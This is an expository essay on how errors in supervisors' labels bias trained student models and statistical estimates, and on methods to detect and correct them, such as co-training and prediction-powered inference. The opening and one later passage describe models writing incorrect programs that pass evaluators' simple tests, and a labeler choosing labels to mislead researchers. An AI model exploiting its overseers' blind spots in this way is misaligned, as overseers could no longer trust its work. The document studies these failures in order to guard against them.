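A developer could blind the human supervisors to the code by having them judge a program only by running it, while the student model reads only the code. Elegant comments and reassuring variable names could not then sway the supervisors. But their mistakes would still depend on which bugs their tests miss, and a student might learn to recognize those bugs in the code. Wen and colleagues saw models write incorrect programs that passed evaluators' simple tests.

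Blinding also does not stop assessors from making mistakes. At best, it makes their error rates the same for treated and untreated patients with the same true outcome. Uniform error rates still shrink the estimated difference between the groups. The estimate also shrinks when a supervisor who lacks the student's information reports a best guess.

### Co-training

In machine learning, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell used uniform shrinkage to good effect in a method that they called co-training, published in 1998. As Wang and Zhou (2017) describe it in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, the method suits cases with two separate sets of evidence, called views. A web page, for example, has the words on the page itself and the words of the links that point to it from other pages. Co-training works as follows:

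1. Train one classifier on each view, using a small number of pages with correct labels.
2. Have each classifier label some new pages, and add these to the other classifier's training data.
3. Retrain both classifiers and repeat.

In each round, one classifier is the supervisor and the other is the student, and the student can't see the supervisor's cues. Blum and Mitchell proved that two weak classifiers can reach any desired accuracy this way if their views are independent given the truth. Independence here means that once the true category of a page is known, the words in its links provide no further information about the words on the page.

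The reason is that, among pages of the same true category, misleading links are then equally common whatever the page says. The supervisor's error rates are therefore the same at every value of the student's inputs. If both rates are 30 percent and p is the true probability of yes, the earlier formula for uniform error rates gives

E[S|X] = 0.3 + (1 − 0.3 − 0.3)p = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This share equals one half exactly when p does, so a student that learns it and gives the more likely answer will answer as well as one trained on correct labels.

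The noise makes learning slower. In a standard bound that Wang and Zhou use, the number of labels a student needs is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. By this bound, the student needs 6.25 times as many labels at a 30 percent error rate as it would with correct labels, and 100 times as many at 45 percent.

Blum and Mitchell assumed that the inputs determine the truth. Blanchard and colleagues extended the result to cases where the inputs do not determine it and the two error rates are unknown and unequal.

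Independence given the truth is a strong assumption. Suppose the category is "university course". A chemistry course is likely to have the word "chemistry" both on its page and in the links to it. If the link classifier misses chemistry courses more often than other courses, its false-negative rate is higher for course pages with that word, and a student that reads the page can learn to reject those pages.

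According to Wang and Zhou, Abney later weakened the assumption by showing that co-training can succeed when the views are weakly dependent. Wang and Zhou also show that two views are unnecessary if the two classifiers disagree enough. Different learning methods can produce that disagreement even when both classifiers see the same data. The improvement then stops after some number of rounds, as the error rates and the disagreement stabilize. If the classifiers never disagreed, each would just be training on its own answers. In the weak-to-strong experiments by Goel and colleagues, students likewise gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own.

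### When copying a mistake costs more than it saves

Lang and colleagues prove a generalization of Blum and Mitchell's result that also covers supervisors that read the same text as the student. Such a supervisor's errors are not random noise, so what matters is whether the student can copy them without also getting other cases wrong.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 cases whose true answer is yes, and mistakenly labels 300 of them no. Under Blum and Mitchell's assumption, any inputs that account for a third of the 300 mislabeled cases also account for a third of the 700 correctly labeled ones. A student that answers no for those inputs matches 100 wrong labels but contradicts about 233 correct ones, so it fits the labels better by giving the true answer, yes.

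The student does not need so large a margin. If copying the 100 mistakes forced it to contradict even 101 correct labels, it would still fit the labels better by getting all the cases right. Nor do the cases have to look identical to the student. Lang and colleagues give each case a neighborhood of similar cases, such as paraphrases of the same document. Their condition, called expansion, has two parts:

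- a set A of cases, for example those with correct labels, and a set B, for example those with wrong ones;
- a requirement that, for every sufficiently large subset U of B, the neighbors of U make up more than c times as large a share of A as U makes up of B.

Independence given the truth corresponds to a c of about 1. In the example, if the student always treats neighbors alike, any c above 300/700, or about 0.43, makes copying a losing strategy. Lang and colleagues also allow a student that treats most but not all neighbors alike, and they need the condition only for sets of mistakes that the student could make.

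This explains why the word-counting student copied the rule about "incredible" and "horrible". The student can give a different label to a paraphrase that avoids the two words, so it can copy the rule's mistakes without contradicting any correct labels. Lang and colleagues report that a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representations did better than the rule. Such representations tend to place paraphrases close together, which makes it harder for the classifier to label them differently.

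Expansion therefore depends on the student as well as the data. Lang and colleagues show that researchers can check it from a finite sample. They found some evidence that it holds on real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

### Effects of the truth and causes of the truth

The supervisor's error is plausibly independent of the student's inputs, given the truth, when those inputs and the supervisor's cues are both effects of the truth. For example, a bug in a program can cause crashes, which the supervisor sees, and trigger warnings from an automatic code checker, which the student sees. Both signs are unreliable, but their errors may have unrelated causes.

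The condition generally doesn't hold when the student's inputs and the supervisor's cues both affect the outcome. Suppose a program fails if its input code, its database code or both have a bug. The two kinds of bug are unrelated, and each occurs in half of programs. The student sees whether the input code has a bug. The supervisor sees only the database code and predicts failure if it has a bug.

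The supervisor is always right about failing programs whose input code is sound, because the bug must then be in the database code. When the input code has a bug, the program fails whether or not the database code does too, and the supervisor misses half of these failures. Its false-negative rate is 0 or 50 percent, depending on the student's input. The table compares this case with one in which half of all programs have a bug, and the crashes and the warnings each indicate the truth 75 percent of the time, independently.

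| | Two effects of the truth | Two causes of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the supervisor's labels | 75% | 75% |
| True chance of yes, student's input negative | 25% | 50% |
| True chance of yes, student's input positive | 75% | 100% |
| Share of yes labels, input negative | 37.5% | 50% |
| Share of yes labels, input positive | 62.5% | 50% |

With two effects, the student learns half the true difference between the programs and ranks them correctly. With two causes, it wrongly learns that its input makes no difference, even though a bug in the input code guarantees failure.

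The condition can also hold when the input is a cause of the truth and the supervisor's cue is an effect of it. In a blinded trial, for example, the treatment changes the patient's health, and the assessor sees the signs of that health. Rambachan and colleagues rely on the same structure when they assume that payments to farmers affect satellite images only by changing whether the fields burn.

Two effects of the truth stop being independent if something else influences both. For example, popular programs get more crash reports because more people run them. If the student can tell from the code that a program is popular, it will learn to expect more bugs in popular programs than they really have.

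### What the designs cost

Each design gives up some information. Suppose the truth is X + b × length, the grader's label adds another 0.5 × length, and length has variance 1 and is unrelated to X. A student that sees length makes a mean squared error of 0.25, and one that does not makes an error of b². Withholding length therefore helps only if b is between −0.5 and 0.5, that is, if the true effect of length is smaller than the grader's error about it. Hiding information from the supervisor can make its labels less accurate. If a uniform error rate rises from 30 to 40 percent as a result, the bound Wang and Zhou use implies that the student needs four times as many labels. The supervisor may also still get the hidden information from something correlated with it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which the assessors were supposed to be blinded but could tell who had received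 the experimental treatment, for instance because its ceramic material was visible on the X-rays.

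## How can harmful error be detected and corrected?

When hiding the misleading cues is impractical, developers can try to measure the error. The most direct way is to regress the label error on the student's inputs in a random validation sample, which estimates the bias in each coefficient. A flexible student can also learn nonlinear patterns, so developers should fit a flexible model to the errors and test it on held-out validation cases. If this model predicts the held-out errors better than a constant does, the student can learn part of the error.

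Failing to find a pattern in the errors is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose 10 percent of yes-or-no labels are wrong, equally often in each direction, and an input has a standard deviation of 1. With 400 checked cases, the slope from regressing the error on that input has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so we could easily miss a bias of 3 points.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, argue that economists who analyze AI-generated labels need such a sample. They treat the language model as a black box, because its complexity and undisclosed training data rule out the usual statistical assumptions about its errors. In their applications to finance and politics, changing the model or rewording the prompt altered the size, sign and significance of the estimated coefficients. Without true labels, a researcher can't tell which version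 is closest to the truth.

### Why agreement scores are not enough

Researchers usually report an accuracy or agreement score instead of correcting their results for measurement error. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to classify texts. They found that 85 percent of the studies reported such scores, but only one study corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

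Cohen's kappa is a common agreement score. It has the same formula as the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, but the expected agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each assigned its "yes" labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Yue proves that a high kappa does little to limit the error in a regression slope. Kappa depends on how many mistakes a labeler makes but not on where they fall, which affects the slope. In the news-comment data, a labeler that flags as many comments as the crowd and has a kappa of 0.9 mislabels only 1.4 percent of them. Yet the slope of toxicity on reply depth under its labels could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, compared with −0.12 under the crowd's labels. The slope would reach the upper extreme if the labeler missed toxic comments at the top of threads and flagged harmless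 ones at the bottom.

Those are worst cases, and agreement was more informative for the labelers that Yue tested. In six of seven datasets, labelers with a higher kappa tended to distort the slope less, and no labeler with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the sign of a pattern. But agreement was a poor way to choose among similar labelers. Among seven language models that flagged as many comments as the crowd, Claude Sonnet agreed with the crowd most and distorted the slope most.

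A check can also fail because it covers the wrong cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) studied 35,618 job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. Almost every job it labeled remote was remote, so a check of those postings alone would have found few errors. But the model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8 percent more than similar ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40 percent too small. The label was a regressor in this study, so the bias arose differently than it would if the label were the outcome. Still, a validation sample for a supervisor should include cases the supervisor labeled negative.

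### Looking for the pattern where it should not exist

With yes-or-no labels, a regression of the error on the inputs reflects both the shrinkage that even uniform error rates cause and mistakes that depend on the inputs. A placebo check isolates some of these input-dependent mistakes by using only cases whose true answer is no, so every yes is a false positive. If false positives are unrelated to the inputs, the share of yeses should be the same at every input value.

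Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, the share that Claude Haiku flagged as toxic rose by 1.02 percentage points per reply level. Yue compared this with the labels of one randomly chosen crowd rater, whose false positive rate rose by only 0.01 points. The comparison is needed because borderline comments could be more common deep in a thread, which would lead even careful people to make more false positives there.

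Known negatives may be easier to find than a full validation sample. For example, a developer might have a collection of programs that mathematicians have proved correct. But the placebo check cannot detect a pattern in the false negatives, which were the more common mistake in the food stamp surveys. Finding that pattern requires the same check among known positives.

Yue combines these pieces in an exact formula for any linear pattern. Haiku's slope exceeds the crowd's by 1.05 points per level. False positives account for 0.95 of that difference, and shrinkage of the crowd's slightly negative slope toward zero accounts for about 0.06. The small remainder comes from changes in the share of toxic comments that Haiku catches.

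### Why correcting for overall error rates can backfire

The correction for uniform error rates divides the slope by 1 minus the sum of the two rates. For Haiku, this divisor is about 0.46, so the correction changes the slope from +0.93 to +2.02, further from the crowd's −0.12.

Haiku's slope of +0.93 is the sum of the crowd's slope, shrunk from −0.12 to about −0.06, and a false rise of about 0.99. Dividing by 0.46 restores the crowd's slope to −0.12 but more than doubles the false rise, to 2.14. The uniform correction failed in the food stamp surveys for a similar reason. Across the labelers, datasets and patterns that Yue examined, the uniform correction moved the estimate further from the human-labeled value in 56 percent of the cases where it could be calculated.

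Sometimes researchers have only error rates. For example, they might guess donors' race from their names and check the guesses against voter records, which don't show donations. For regressors labeled this way, Christensen and colleagues use a bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets to see how far an estimate typically is from the truth. They show that a simple version, which treats the AI labels as correct and adds further mistakes to them, generally gets the bias wrong. Their version draws each true label together with its AI label, so the artificial data contain the right kind of mistakes.

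This method still requires the mistakes to be nearly unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. The model's mistakes in Farahat violate that condition, because the remote jobs it missed paid more than the ones it detected. Since the method is for mislabeled regressors, it also would not directly correct a supervisor's labels, which are outcomes.

### Measuring the correction directly

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid error rates altogether. To estimate an average, they take three steps:

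1. Average the weak labels over a large set of N cases.
2. Average the label errors in a random sample of n cases with true labels.
3. Subtract the average error from the average label.

As a formula,

estimate = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ − (1/n) Σ (Sⱼ − Yⱼ).

Suppose an AI model labels 31 percent of 10,000 programs as buggy. Experts check another 400 programs, drawn at random from the same source, and find 148 with bugs. The model missed 32 of these and wrongly flagged 4 others. Its average error is (4 − 32)/400, or −7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 31 + 7 = 38 percent.

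The method works because the average weak label equals the average correct label plus the average error, whatever pattern the error follows. The average error in a random sample of checked cases is an unbiased estimate of the overall average error, so subtracting it removes the bias. Yue proves that a closely related estimate stays unbiased even if the labeler knows all the correct labels and chooses its own labels to mislead the researchers, as long as it doesn't know which cases they will check.

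A bad labeler does reduce precision. The 95 percent interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √[Var(S − Y)/n + Var(S)/N].

In the example, this is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.7 with only the experts' 400 labels. The experts would have had to check about 1,000 programs to do as well without the model. But if the errors vary more than the truth does, the weak labels make the interval wider. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the weak labels less weight when they are poor.

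The same subtraction corrects a regression slope. Researchers use all the cases to estimate the slope of the weak labels on an input, then subtract the slope of the label error on that input in the validation sample. With Haiku's labels and a perfectly estimated error slope, the result would be 0.93 − 1.05 = −0.12, which is the crowd's slope.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies the correction to individual labels. If researchers check a case with a known probability π, its corrected label is

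- S if they did not check it;
- S + (Y − S)/π if they did.

Over repeated random draws, the corrected label averages S + (Y − S) = Y for every case. Researchers can then use the corrected labels in a regression as if they were the true labels.

Because π can differ between cases, researchers can check the most informative cases more often. Yue's sampling method favors comments that strongly influence the slope and have labels that are hard to predict. With 1,000 human labels, its interval typically extended 0.54 points per level on each side, which was narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rising slope. Even with 8,000 labels, the method could not distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

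Uniform sampling can fail when a few cases have most of the weight. With 250 labels, the nominal 95 percent intervals from *PPI++* contained the true value 89 percent of the time on average, and only 55 percent in the worst case.

Another method models how the error rates vary with the inputs and estimates them together with the regression. In simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, it was the only one of four such corrections that could handle outcome errors related to the regressors. Unlike the subtraction method, it needs a reasonably accurate model of the mistakes.

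### When the checkers are wrong

All these corrections replace the labeler's errors with the errors of the people who check its labels. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) illustrates this with datasets of political protests. Definitions of a protest differ on whether to include events where the protesters are violent. If experts follow a definition that doesn't suit the research question, the corrected estimate will be biased however carefully they apply it. In simulations, a more accurate language model made the estimates more precise but did not remove this bias.

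Checkers may also need to be blinded to information that could bias their judgments. Farahat read job postings both with and without the salary in view. When the salary was visible, the relationship between pay and judgments of whether a job was remote was about three times as steep, though the evidence was not conclusive. If people checking a supervisor's validation sample were swayed in the same way, they would introduce a new error related to the inputs that the check is meant to protect.

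### Combining several imperfect labelers

If no one can provide true labels, researchers can try to infer the error rates from how often several labelers agree. A method that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979) assumes that, once the true answer is known, one labeler's mistakes don't help predict another's. Three labelers are then enough for yes-or-no questions. Their answers can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations give seven independent numbers, enough to solve for seven unknowns: the share of true yeses and two error rates for each labeler. The equations have two solutions, which swap yes and no, so researchers must also assume that the labelers do better than chance.

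This method fails when mistakes are shared, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If three AI models made identical mistakes, they would always agree, and the method would put their error rates at zero.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by requiring independence only among cases with the same true answer and the same observed features, such as length or a numerical summary of the text's meaning. All the models may therefore make more mistakes on comments that contain "you", as long as they don't tend to flag the same ones among similar harmless comments with "you". The method then gives valid estimates for regressions with the label as either the outcome or a regressor.

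Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and randomly varying the prompts to make independence more plausible. Adding a fourth labeler also allows a test of independence, because there are then 15 independent frequencies and only nine unknowns. The method performed well in their validation study, where independence held only approximately. But the test cannot rule out every shared mistake, because four models that gave identical answers would pass it even if they were often wrong.

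The assumption is doubtful for AI models, which often share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, and some of which learn from one another's output. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that with no limit on how the models' errors can be related, the answers alone can't rule out any share of true yeses from 0 to 100 percent, because the models might respond to true yeses and true noes in exactly the same way.

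Asking one model repeatedly is even less informative. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge answers to reasoning questions, with each model judging each answer ten times. On a dataset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten judgments were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. N judgments are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same answer. On this dataset, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

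When Zhang and Martinez then estimated the error rates as if the judgments were independent, they underestimated the combined error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Their 95 percent interval for the rate of accepting incorrect answers never contained the value based on human labels. Allowing for correlation raised the interval's coverage to 90 percent on the balanced dataset, but repeating the judgments cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

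### Training a student on corrected labels

Most of these methods were built to estimate a statistic, such as an average or a slope. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* distinguishes this goal from classifying individual documents. A student needs labels whose average is correct at every value of its inputs, which is a much stronger requirement than a correct overall average.

The corrected labels of design-based supervised learning do meet this condition, because each one equals the true label on average. In our terms, their error is classical relative to any inputs, but they are very noisy. Suppose experts check 4 percent of the cases. If checked, a harmless case that the supervisor wrongly flagged gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.04 = −24, and a case it wrongly failed to flag gets 25. With the 9 percent error rate from the bug example, 10,000 such labels estimate an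 average about as precisely as 1,000 true labels. A large network might memorize the extreme values instead of averaging them out.

Correcting the training loss raises a similar problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their results for convex losses, which include those of linear and logistic regression but generally not those of neural networks. With cross-entropy, the correction for each separately checked case equals the label error times the student's log-odds of yes. A network that distinguishes the mislabeled cases from the rest can therefore lower its loss without limit by making its predictions for them ever more extreme, while learning little about other cases.

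It may be more practical to train a small model to predict the label error from the inputs, then subtract its predictions from the weak labels. This suits errors that are simpler to learn than the task. For example, a few hundred checked comments could be enough to learn that false flags increase with the number of second-person words, but would not be enough to train a model to recognize toxicity. If the error is as hard to learn as the task, predicting it may take as many true labels as training the student on them directly.

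The methods for several labelers can also produce training labels. They use the labelers' answers to estimate the probability that the correct answer is yes for each case. If they also take full account of the student's inputs, these probabilities are best guesses whose errors are harmless. This holds only if the independence assumption does, and otherwise the student learns the labelers' shared mistakes.

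Correcting a statistic can still help developers evaluate a student model. Suppose the student agrees with 80 percent of the weak labels on a large test set. In a random sample with checked labels, the student agrees with the correct labels 6 percentage points more often than with the weak ones, so its estimated accuracy is 86 percent. Developers could use such estimates to decide when to stop training, a decision that required correct labels in the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

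### When no one can supply the truth

Some checks don't require anyone to know the right answer. If an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, any change in the label is a change in the error. Yue ran such a test by replacing "you" with "they" in comments. The test relies on the judgment that this edit doesn't change the right answer, and no person rated the edited comments in that study. Such tests can find only the misleading cues that someone thinks to edit.

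Developers can also plant cases with known answers, for instance by inserting bugs into working programs, although planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. If two supervisors disagree on 20 percent of yes-or-no cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percent. A low rate of disagreement doesn't show that their error rates are low, because both may be wrong when they agree.

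Limits on a supervisor's error rates, if they are available from elsewhere, give a range for the truth. Chen and colleagues show that if the supervisor labels a share w of cases yes, its false-positive rate is at most a and its false-negative rate is at most b, then the true share of yeses lies between

(w − a)/(1 − a) and w/(1 − b).

In the earlier example, the supervisor reported bugs in 26 percent of short programs and 42 percent of long ones. If a is at most 10 percent and b at most 25 percent for both kinds of program, the true shares are between 18 and 35 percent for short programs and between 36 and 56 percent for long ones. A larger share of long programs must then have bugs, though the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 38 points. If the supervisor might miss 30 percent of bugs, the two ranges overlap, and long programs might not have bugs more often. People would usually have to measure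 these limits on problems they can check, and a supervisor may make more mistakes on problems people can't check.
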